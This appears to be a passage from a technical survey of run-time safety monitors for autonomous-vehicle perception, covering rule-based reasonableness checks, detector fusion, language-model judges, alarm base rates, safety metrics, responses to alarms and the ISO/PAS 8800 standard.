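The mailbox counts as an object, and objects can't move by themselves, so the description is unreasonable. If the description ends with "in a hurricane", the monitor changes the action from "move" to "propel". A hurricane can propel a mailbox, so the description becomes reasonable. Gilpin programmed this exception by hand for hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods.

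When the monitor finds no link between a noun and a permitted category, it labels the description unreasonable. It rejects "a man pushes the wind" because nothing in ConceptNet connects the wind to the things that a person can push. This default makes the monitor strict, but the monitor can't distinguish an impossible scene from a gap in the database. The categories are also coarse. For example, the list of permitted roles allows a vehicle to ingest things, as a person does.

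A second version checks driving plans against rules from the Massachusetts driving handbook. A script searched the handbook for sentences with words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 candidate rules, and Gilpin kept 90 of them. If a car plans to drive on while a pedestrian is in the road, the monitor labels the plan unreasonable and outputs the pedestrian as the reason.

### A hamburger crosses the street

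Gilpin tested the first version on 100 invented descriptions, half of them reasonable and half not. It misjudged 18:

| Cause of the mistake | Reasonable description rejected | Unreasonable description accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 8 | 6 |
| Parser | 2 | 2 |

The monitor raised a false alarm on 20 percent of the reasonable descriptions and missed 16 percent of the unreasonable ones. For example, it accepted a hamburger crossing the street, and its explanation began, "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own." ConceptNet contained the links "hamburger is a food" and "food is an animal", and the monitor combined them correctly. Anyone who reads the explanation can see which fact is wrong and delete it, which is much easier than finding the cause of a network's error.

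The monitor made no mistakes on driving plans, but there were only 24, covering every combination of four traffic light states, three car movements, and a pedestrian or none. Gilpin and Kagal expect lower accuracy once the monitor needs more complex rules for realistic driving.

They also asked 100 people to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing), and the average was 3.94. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people can find an explanation convincing without knowing whether the description matches any real scene. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone to detect an error.

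### Plausible but false

A reasonable description can still be wrong. If a network describes a woman pushing a bicycle as a woman walking a dog, the monitor accepts the caption because women do walk dogs. Gilpin (2019), in the thesis *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, acknowledges that checking whether a caption fits its photograph is much harder than checking it against rules. Gilpin adds that wrong captions from real networks are often plausible in this way, but did not test the monitor on any.

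This limitation is serious because perception systems often make plausible errors, as ViT-3B did when it called a wall clock a sundial. Gilpin mentions an attack in which a few pieces of tape caused a vision system to read a stop sign as a 45 mph sign. Both signs belong at the roadside, so a rule about what signs can do would not catch the error. A rule that used a map of known stop signs might, but the monitor would then rely on specific knowledge of the place. The monitor also has nothing to check when a network misses an object and outputs nothing about it.

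Conversely, true descriptions can be implausible. A lorry may carry traffic lights along a motorway, and someone may push a mailbox across a street. A monitor that rejects every such description raises false alarms in the unusual situations where a car most depends on its perception system.

### Weighing reasons by priority

Gilpin's wider architecture, Anomaly Detection through Explanations, uses an "explanation synthesizer" to decide which part of a car to trust when the monitors for two parts disagree. Because a camera network outputs labels and lidar outputs points, the architecture first translates all outputs into short statements of the same form, such as "object 4 is moving". A reasonableness monitor checks each part's statements and adds its reasons. The synthesizer then tests these against a list of priorities: passenger safety, the passenger's feeling of safety, comfort and efficiency,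 in that order.

Gilpin implemented only the first priority. An object $x$ is a threat at moment $s$ if it is moving, near and large:

$$\text{threat}(x,s) \Leftrightarrow \text{moving}(x,s) \wedge \text{near}(x,s) \wedge \text{large}(x,s)$$

Under one rule, the passenger is safe between two successive moments if the car keeps the same speed and direction and there is no threat at either moment. When a part reports something that violates this rule, the synthesizer gives that part's evidence more weight. Because the rules are explicit, their gaps are easy to find. For example, a fire engine parked across the lane is not a threat under these rules because it isn't moving.

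Sometimes several explanations are reasonable but lead to different actions. In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin suggests simulating what would happen under each explanation and dropping those that end in danger, but leaves this to future work.

### The Tempe crash with a different culprit

Gilpin used the architecture to analyse a simulation of the Tempe crash. In the simulation, the camera system's label for the pedestrian alternates between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object", while lidar steadily detects a large moving object. The camera system's monitor flags its output as unreasonable because one object can't be all three. The lidar monitor rates the lidar output as reasonable. The synthesizer therefore relies on lidar, discounts the camera and recommends that the car veer and slow down.

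The real sensors behaved differently from those in Gilpin's experiment. Gilpin worked from the preliminary accident report, and the thesis attributes the changing labels only to the car's software, while the NTSB's final report attributes them to lidar. The pedestrian became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. Gilpin also entered the camera labels by hand and altered the lidar data, because the simulator could not show a person pushing a bicycle. The experiment therefore tests whether the synthesizer reasons correctly from a given set of outputs, but doesn't show that the synthesizer would have prevented the crash.

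Given the real outputs, the monitor would have found the lidar labels unreasonable. A synthesizer that then discounted everything from lidar would have discarded the best evidence that something was on the road. Gilpin suggests avoiding this by distrusting the label but keeping the detection as evidence of an object at that place. The threat rule would still require evidence that the object was moving. According to the NTSB, Uber's software could not determine a velocity when lidar first detected the pedestrian, so the monitor itself would have had to measure her movement from the lidar points.

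### Scrambled labels

For a larger test, Gilpin needed perception errors, but public driving datasets come with corrected labels. Gilpin wanted to use the mistakes of the leading detectors on nuScenes, but most were not open source, so Gilpin inserted artificial errors instead. In each frame, software selected a random half of the labelled objects and either replaced each object's label or changed its size by up to two standard deviations. The table shows averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects, as percentages of all objects.

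| How the system resolves conflicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer (report every part's alarm) | 85.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Always prefer one part | 88.9 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Give priority to safety | 93.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Half of the objects were wrong, so the last row means the system missed about 3 percent of the errors and raised an alarm on about 10 percent of the correct objects. Weighing the reasons reduced both kinds of mistake, while preferring one part reduced only the missed errors.

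Random label swaps are probably easier to detect than real errors. In one example, the software relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the monitor flagged the cone as too tall. A real detector is more likely to confuse a van with a small truck, and the object's size may be plausible for either label. The size changes were harder to detect, because many of them left the object within the normal range. Gilpin reports that much larger changes would bring the mistakes close to zero.

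The explanation for the traffic cone ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right." The pedestrian was on the right. The monitor had correctly found an error, but a car that followed this advice would have ignored a person because of a wrong label.

### Learning the rules

Hand-written rules cover only the errors that someone has thought of. Gilpin also let a small robot car add rules when an error recurred in its log, but concluded that on real roads a person would have to approve each new rule. Otherwise, a car that often detected ambulances driving through red lights might add a rule allowing it to do the same.

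*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, by Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025), learns rules about a detector's own mistakes from its training data. Each rule has the form

$$\text{error}(i,c,x) \Leftarrow \big(f_i(x) = c\big) \wedge \text{cue}(x)$$

Under each rule, detector $i$ is probably wrong to give object $x$ the class $c$ if a certain cue is present. One cue might be that the box around a "pedestrian" is far larger than the boxes around pedestrians in training. People propose the cues, and the learning procedure selects those that indicate errors. A setting limits how many correct detections the rules may discard.

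Removing suspicious outputs makes the remaining ones more precise but loses objects. The researchers tried to recover these by using six detectors, each trained on aerial images in different weather, and choosing which of them to believe for which class. They treat this as abduction, which means looking for the hypothesis that best accounts for the observations. A hypothesis $H$ is a list of accepted combinations, such as "believe the snow detector about pedestrians". The method looks for

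$$\max_H \ \text{Pred}(H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Inc}(H) \le \delta$$

where $\text{Pred}(H)$ is the number of labels that the accepted combinations assign, $\text{Inc}(H)$ is the rate at which they give one object two classes, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable rate.

Suppose the method has accepted 90 labels without conflicts, and the snow detector reports 10 pedestrians, 6 of which already have the label "vehicle". Accepting all 10 would give 6 conflicts in 100 labels, which is too many if $\delta$ is 5 percent. A stricter error rule might remove 4 of the 10, including 3 of the conflicting ones. That leaves 3 conflicts in 96 labels, or 3.1 percent, so the method can accept the remaining 6. If an object still has two labels, the method keeps the one with the higher confidence.

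On 15 sets of simulated images with mixed weather, the exact version of this method had an F1 score that was, on average, 13.6 percent higher in relative terms than that of the best single detector. The largest gain was from 0.45 to 0.57. Majority voting did far worse than the best single detector on most of the sets.

The researchers used the correct boxes from the simulator to decide which detections referred to the same object, but a drone over a real disaster area has no such boxes. The voting rule also matters a great deal. In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried several rules with newer detectors. Choosing the most common label among the detectors that had found the object scored 0.64, and abduction scored 0.63 or 0.64 depending on the version. They had first removed all detections that matched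 no real object, so the comparison covers wrong labels but not invented objects.

Abduction had a clear advantage only when the researchers simulated an attacker who made three of the six detectors agree on a wrong label. When these attacks affected 90 percent of the objects, abduction scored 0.42 and voting scored 0.35. The researchers also tested a pair of detectors, one for ordinary images and one for infrared images. On unaltered data, abduction had almost no disagreements to resolve between the two and gave the same result as voting.

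The 2026 paper also replaces the hand-written cues. For each detector, three typical points represent the training embeddings of each class. A small classifier then uses a new detection's distances to all these points to estimate the probability of an error. The classifier was right 74 percent of the time when it flagged an error, but it found only 19 percent of the errors. The final F1 scores were within 0.002 of those with hand-written cues, although the two kinds of rule caught different mistakes. The new rules need no knowledge of the scene, but their reasons are less useful. An engineer who reads "the error probability is above the threshold" does not learn what to look at, as they would from "the box is too large for a pedestrian".

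### Language models as judges

Language models contain far more general knowledge than ConceptNet and accept descriptions in any wording, so developers also use them to judge outputs. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model can do this while a car is driving, because it doesn't need the correct answer for comparison.

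One method has a vision-language model describe the same image several times, then checks whether each of the other descriptions supports each sentence of the first. It removes sentences with little support. If only one description out of five mentions a cyclist, the cyclist is probably not in the image.

This can detect errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not errors that the model repeats every time, such as the wrong gaze direction in *HumanSightBench*. It also only removes sentences from the first description, so it can't restore an object that this description left out. *BetterCheck* (2025) considers overlooked objects more dangerous than invented ones, because a car may not brake for an overlooked object, while an invented one may only make it drive too cautiously. It concludes that any vision-language model in a car's perception system needs safeguards.

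A separate model used as a judge may have different weaknesses from the model it checks, but Mahawatta Dona and colleagues warn that it can also hallucinate. A third model could check the second, but each added model would need its own check. The researchers therefore recommend testing candidate models on labelled images before using them in a car. Their own test used 1,000 daytime images from Boston, which people had relabelled because the original annotations contained errors.

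### Checking a car's stated reasons against its path

Some driving models now describe the planned maneuver in words before they output a path, so a judge can check whether the two agree. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies this with Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. At each step, the model produces a sentence such as "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" and a path for the next 6.4 seconds. If the sentence describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane, one of the two is probably wrong.

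To check whether the sentences were good enough to serve as a standard, the researchers first compared 150 of them with the video and judged 50 unreliable. In 43 of these, the sentence misdescribed the scene, for instance by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Of the 75 sentences about keeping the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. A monitor that compares only the sentence with the path accepts a car whose path matches the sentence, even if the reason given in the sentence is false.

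In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the path did not match the sentence. The researchers asked four models to rate how well each pair matched from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raised an alarm. In one version, the models received only the path's coordinates, speeds and accelerations. In the other, they also received how far the car would be from the centre of its lane, which software calculated using a map. The table gives the F1 scores and the typical time per rating for the second version.

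| Judge | Without lane data | With lane data | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

With lane data, Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. A simpler monitor that matched phrases from a fixed list scored only 0.38.

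The lane data helped most on curves. In one case the sentence described a nudge to the left, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading and would seem to contradict the sentence without the lane data. Even the small Qwen model did better with this data than Opus 5.5 did without it.

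Other mistakes remained. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. It also rejected a promise to keep distance because the car accelerated slightly, although the judge had no data on the distance to the car ahead.

Mismatches are only loosely related to danger. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. Even a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would have missed those 2 and raised alarms on 19 safe paths. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone, and people had removed the unreliable sentences before the judges saw them. A car in traffic would have to do that filtering itself, so the score of 0.82 is probably higher than a complete monitor would reach.

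### When the judge is opaque too

A language model has broader knowledge than Gilpin's monitor but lacks the monitor's main advantage, which is that engineers can trace its mistakes to their source. Gilpin traced 14 of 18 mistakes to ConceptNet and the other 4 to the parser, and correcting a false link fixes every verdict that depends on it. When a language model misjudges a scene, engineers can describe the error but can't find a faulty entry to correct, just as with the perception network. The model may write a reason for its verdict, but like other written explanations, that reason may not be what produced the verdict. And if the model learned from images similar to those used to train the perception network, it may accept the network's mistakes as correct.

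Alpamayo produces a new path every tenth of a second, but the judges that generate text took seconds to rate each one. Jev 1.14 was fast enough, or nearly so, because it outputs only a probability for each possible rating. But it gives no reasons, and it raised 22 false alarms where Opus 5.5 raised 4. Yu and colleagues note that checking every path may be unnecessary, since successive paths overlap by several seconds.

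In their lane data, ordinary software calculated the car's position in its lane, and the language model only had to decide whether that position matched the sentence. This division seems useful because an engineer who doubts a verdict can check the calculation against the map and give the same numbers to another judge. Less of the decision is opaque, but someone still has to anticipate which measurements the judge will need.

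## Judging a monitor and acting on its alarms

Every monitor described so far catches some errors and raises some false alarms. Whether a monitor makes a vehicle safer depends on facts that its score doesn't reflect, such as how often the perception system is wrong.

### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a perception system errs in one frame out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 90 percent of the errors with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. In 100,000 frames there are 100 errors, of which the monitor catches 90. It also raises an alarm on 5 percent of the 99,900 correct frames, or 4,995 times. If $e$ is the error rate, $d$ the share of errors caught and $a$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

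$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,e}{d\,e + a\,(1-e)} = \frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.018$$

Fewer than two alarms in 100 are real. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09 percent.

Improving the perception system makes the monitor's alarms less trustworthy. If developers reduce the system's errors to one in 10,000 frames and leave the monitor unchanged, only about one alarm in 560 will be real. Tests can make alarms look more trustworthy than they will be on the road, because errors are often more common in tests. In the test of TRIM, the lidar monitor, 15 percent of frames contained a missed road user.

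Waiting for three alarms in a row probably filters out fewer false alarms than it would if alarms were independent from frame to frame. Successive frames look much alike, so an odd shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. If alarms were independent, three in a row would occur on only 0.0125 percent of correct sequences, but on 73 percent of errors that last for three frames. If one sequence in 1,000 contained such an error, 85 percent of the triple alarms would then be real.

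### When two sensors fail together

Comparing two sensors seems to offer much stronger protection. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each missed 1 percent of objects, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same object in only 0.01 percent of cases (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that each detector misses 30 percent of objects in fog, and that fog is present 2 percent of the time. For the average to stay at 1 percent, each must miss about 0.41 percent in clear air. The chance that both miss an object is then

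$$0.02 \times 0.30^2 + 0.98 \times 0.0041^2 \approx 0.0018$$

The rate at which both detectors miss an object is 0.18 percent, 18 times the estimate that assumes their errors are independent. A consistency monitor raises no alarm in these cases because neither detector reports an object, so their outputs match.

The true figure could be higher, since the calculation treats the two detectors as independent within the fog. If the densest patches hide the same objects from both detectors, their joint misses in fog alone could reach 0.6 percent of all objects. To detect the problem, developers have to record which objects both detectors miss and under what conditions, because the average miss rates are 1 percent either way. A shortcut that both networks have learned can have the same effect as fog.

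A car can still get some warning from the objects that only one detector misses. In this example, the detectors disagree on 42 percent of objects in fog and on about 0.8 percent in clear air. A sudden run of disagreements therefore suggests that conditions are bad for both detectors, and that there may be other objects they both miss.

### Measuring the whole system

Catching an error is only useful if it changes what happens next. Three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare a whole system with and without its monitor. Developers first define a safety score $S$, which might fall when a car hits someone, and a mission score $M$, which might rise while the car is moving. They average both over many situations:

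$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{monitored}} - S_{\text{unmonitored}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitored}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{unmonitored}} - M_{\text{monitored}}$$

$S_{\text{perfect}}$ is the safety score with error-free perception. In the simplest version, every error is equally dangerous and each measure is a share of all frames. The monitor that detects 90 percent of errors and has a 5 percent false alarm rate would have a safety gain of 0.0009, a residual hazard of 0.0001 and an availability cost of about 0.05.

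Different scores can lead to different conclusions about the same monitor. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and damaged pixels. The monitor triggered emergency braking when the picture lost contrast or when detections changed implausibly between frames.

| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
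|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when evaluated frame by frame. But in terms of what happened to the car, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80 percentage points. The simulation exaggerated the loss of driving time, because a car that had braked once never drove on. It also exaggerated the safety benefit, because the car stopped instantly.

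False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another test, a drone that had lost track of its position had to choose a landing site, and a monitor examined the candidates at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when the researchers counted unsafe candidates, but only about a third when they scored the site where the drone would land. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good site can be dangerous.

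More recent monitors have not solved the problem of availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the planned limits. Another compared the picture's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training pictures. The third checked the network's internal values. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated pictures. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

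| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Picture properties | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31 percent of all pictures. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for safety-critical use. They also regard the monitors as complementary, because the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence, since gains from random rejections would add up similarly. Only the monitor of internal values did clearly better than chance.

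A monitor can also achieve a high safety gain by rejecting almost everything. When the researchers added slight noise to the pictures, the monitor of picture properties caught every error but rejected nearly all of the correct outputs.

### A monitor that names unreliable conditions

Engineers can do more with an alarm if they know which conditions caused it. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) developed a monitor whose rules describe the conditions in which a detector is unreliable. They ran the detector YOLOv5x6 on 6,127 driving photographs and recorded whether it missed anything in each one. They also had each photograph's weather, scene type and time of day, along with measurements such as brightness, contrast and blur.

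The learning procedure goes through the photographs one at a time and groups those with similar conditions. Each group has a typical example $p$. A photograph with conditions $o$ belongs to the group to the degree

$$\mu(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p \rVert^2 / \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how spread out the group is. At a distance of $\sigma$ from the example, the degree is 0.5, and at three times that distance it is 0.1. Engineers call rules with such gradual membership fuzzy. Each group yields one rule: if the conditions resemble the example, expect the detector to be reliable, or unreliable.

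The procedure found ten groups, eight of them reliable. The unreliable ones were very dark city streets on clear nights and some overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the detector's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. An engineer can also test whether the conditions that define an unreliable group cause its errors. But the rule that defines the overcast group is less clear than it sounds, because it uses values such as a contrast score of 3.284, which may not correspond to anything a person would notice.

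A safety calculation also uses figures from the groups, including a miss rate of 23 percent for the accepted conditions. If the car travels at 40 kilometres an hour, encounters a stopped car every 500 metres and records ten frames a second, the chance of encountering one is about 0.0022 per frame. Multiplying this by the miss rate gives 0.0005 hazardous misses per frame, or about one every three minutes. The calculation assumes that every hazardous miss causes a crash, although the car's tracker would keep an object through several missed frames. A safety expert has to judge whether the result is acceptable.

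Salvi and colleagues then used the rules as a run-time monitor on other photographs from the accepted conditions. The table shows how well several monitors detected missed cars that could have led to a collision.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
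| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability only slightly, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have done just as well without reducing availability at all. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can make the system safer without compromising availability, but these figures support only the claim about availability. They attribute the low safety gain to the exclusion of the worst conditions beforehand. The test also contained only about 11 hazardous misses, too few for a firm comparison. On this evidence, the rules are more useful for deciding where a car may drive than for detecting errors while it is driving.

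### Choosing a response

Most research on monitors stops at the alarm, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Yet the right response depends on how far the car can trust the alarm. If a share $p$ of alarms is real, a response prevents harm $H$ when the alarm is real, and it costs $C$ when the alarm is false, then responding is worthwhile if

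$$p\,H > (1-p)\,C$$

With 1.8 percent of alarms real, a response is justified only if it prevents at least 55 times as much harm when the alarm is real as it causes when the alarm is false. Easing off the accelerator may meet this condition, but full braking on a motorway may not, because the car behind could hit the braking car. Uber's braking delay in Tempe was an attempt to limit the harm from needless braking.

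The mildest response is to discount one source and keep driving. A car can switch to a backup sensor or examine part of the scene at higher resolution. It can also use a less specific label, such as "vehicle" for an object that might be a car or a truck. Discounting a source requires knowing which one is wrong and having enough reliable information left, so ignoring one detector doesn't help if fog affects both.

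Slowing down is useful even when the cause of an alarm is unknown. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that drives 20 percent slower needs 36 percent less distance to brake. Slowing down is therefore a reasonable response to weak evidence, unless false alarms are so frequent that the car never reaches normal speed.

Stopping reduces the risk from whatever is ahead, but Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. They also warn against handing control to a person when the situation requires a fast reaction. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the driver got a warning only just before impact. A handover is more suitable when the monitor detects gradually worsening conditions, such as thickening fog, while the driver still has time to react.

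A system can also switch to a simpler controller that engineers have found to be safe. This works well when the fault is in the driving decisions, but less well when perception is at fault, because the simpler controller still needs to know where the road and obstacles are. Often only the learned system can supply that information.

Another possibility is to repair the input or the estimate. Software can remove haze from a picture or fill in damaged pixels before the network processes it again. Such repairs suit known causes, because software that removes haze will not fix a damaged row of pixels. They can also introduce errors, since software that fills in missing pixels has to guess what was there and may leave out a pedestrian.

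### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

Correcting an estimate is easier if developers know how wrong it could be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use this idea for a car that follows another vehicle. The car's perception system estimates its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The correction works as follows:

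1. Before the system goes into use, developers record its estimates in varied weather, together with the true values.
2. A network learns from these records which true states could lie behind each estimate. It is a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary at random from one run to the next, so repeated runs give a range of answers.
3. While the car drives, the software obtains the range for the current estimate and picks the riskiest state in it, leaving out states from which the car could no longer be sure of staying safe.
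4. The controller steers and brakes as if that state were the true one.

Suppose the system reports that the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away. In fog, the true distance could be anywhere from 14 to 23 metres, so the car behaves as if it were 14 metres. In clear weather, the range might be 19 to 21 metres, and the correction would hardly change the car's behaviour. The method needs no alarm and therefore no alarm threshold.

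Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe under three assumptions:

- The controller is safe when it receives perfect information.
- The range always contains the true state.
- An action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The true state is in the range, so the state the software picks is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's action is safe for the picked state, so it is also safe for the true state.

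The assumption about risk is reasonable for following distance, because braking that is hard enough at 14 metres is also hard enough at 20. It is more doubtful for lane position, because a car near the left edge and a car near the right edge may be at equal risk but have to steer in opposite directions.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect information, the car was safe in every scenario, as the proof requires. With the learned perception system, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the 45 with fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the nine clear ones stayed safe. The car took on average 2.8 percent longer to finish the 33 recovered scenarios than it did with perfect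 information, so the correction did not make it safe just by making it drive very slowly.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true state had been outside the range at some point. On separate test data, the range contained the true state, as assumed, 91.2 percent of the time. Success also depended heavily on the controller. Using the same perception system, the correction recovered all 15 bad-weather scenarios under one steering method but only six under another.

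The method seems better suited to inaccurate measurements than to missed objects. If the system reports no vehicle ahead, the plausible states may include both an empty road and a stopped car just beyond the fog. A car that always planned for the worst plausible state would not move. Miao and colleagues also rely on experts to list the environmental conditions that matter, so the range may be wrong in a condition nobody listed.

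### What the standards ask of developers

ISO 21448 treats a perception error as the result of an insufficiency and a triggering condition, and calls for developers to look for both before and after a vehicle goes on the market. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) extended ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to components that use AI.

The document models how root causes lead to errors and sorts errors by their effect on safety. Developers use test results as one input to the safety analysis. For the period after release, the document covers technical safety measures in the vehicle, data collection on the road, and regular reviews of the argument that the system is safe. Developers have to validate and approve a retrained network again before they deploy it. A new insufficiency discovered in operation becomes a source of new safety requirements, as *The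 Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains.

Run-time monitors are safety mechanisms in this scheme. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes one that detects failures of an AI component and switches the vehicle to a safe state, in line with ISO 26262. If the monitor itself uses AI, ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to it, so developers have to analyse its errors too.

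The document sets no general limit for missed errors or false alarms. ISO explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. For each project, developers must instead write an assurance argument, a structured case that their system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. An informative (non-binding) annex in a draft from August 2024 suggests measures including redundancy, calibrated confidence, saliency maps and monitoring of the environment.

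*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for its components. It argues that no such division exists for cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a person to take over. Developers who make the division themselves can easily assume, wrongly, that the components' errors are independent. Suppose they allow the camera and lidar detectors to miss the same object in 0.02 percent of cases. If each detector misses 1 percent of objects and the misses are assumed to be independent, the pair appears to meet the target, at 0.01 percent. In the example with fog, the pair would exceed it ninefold.
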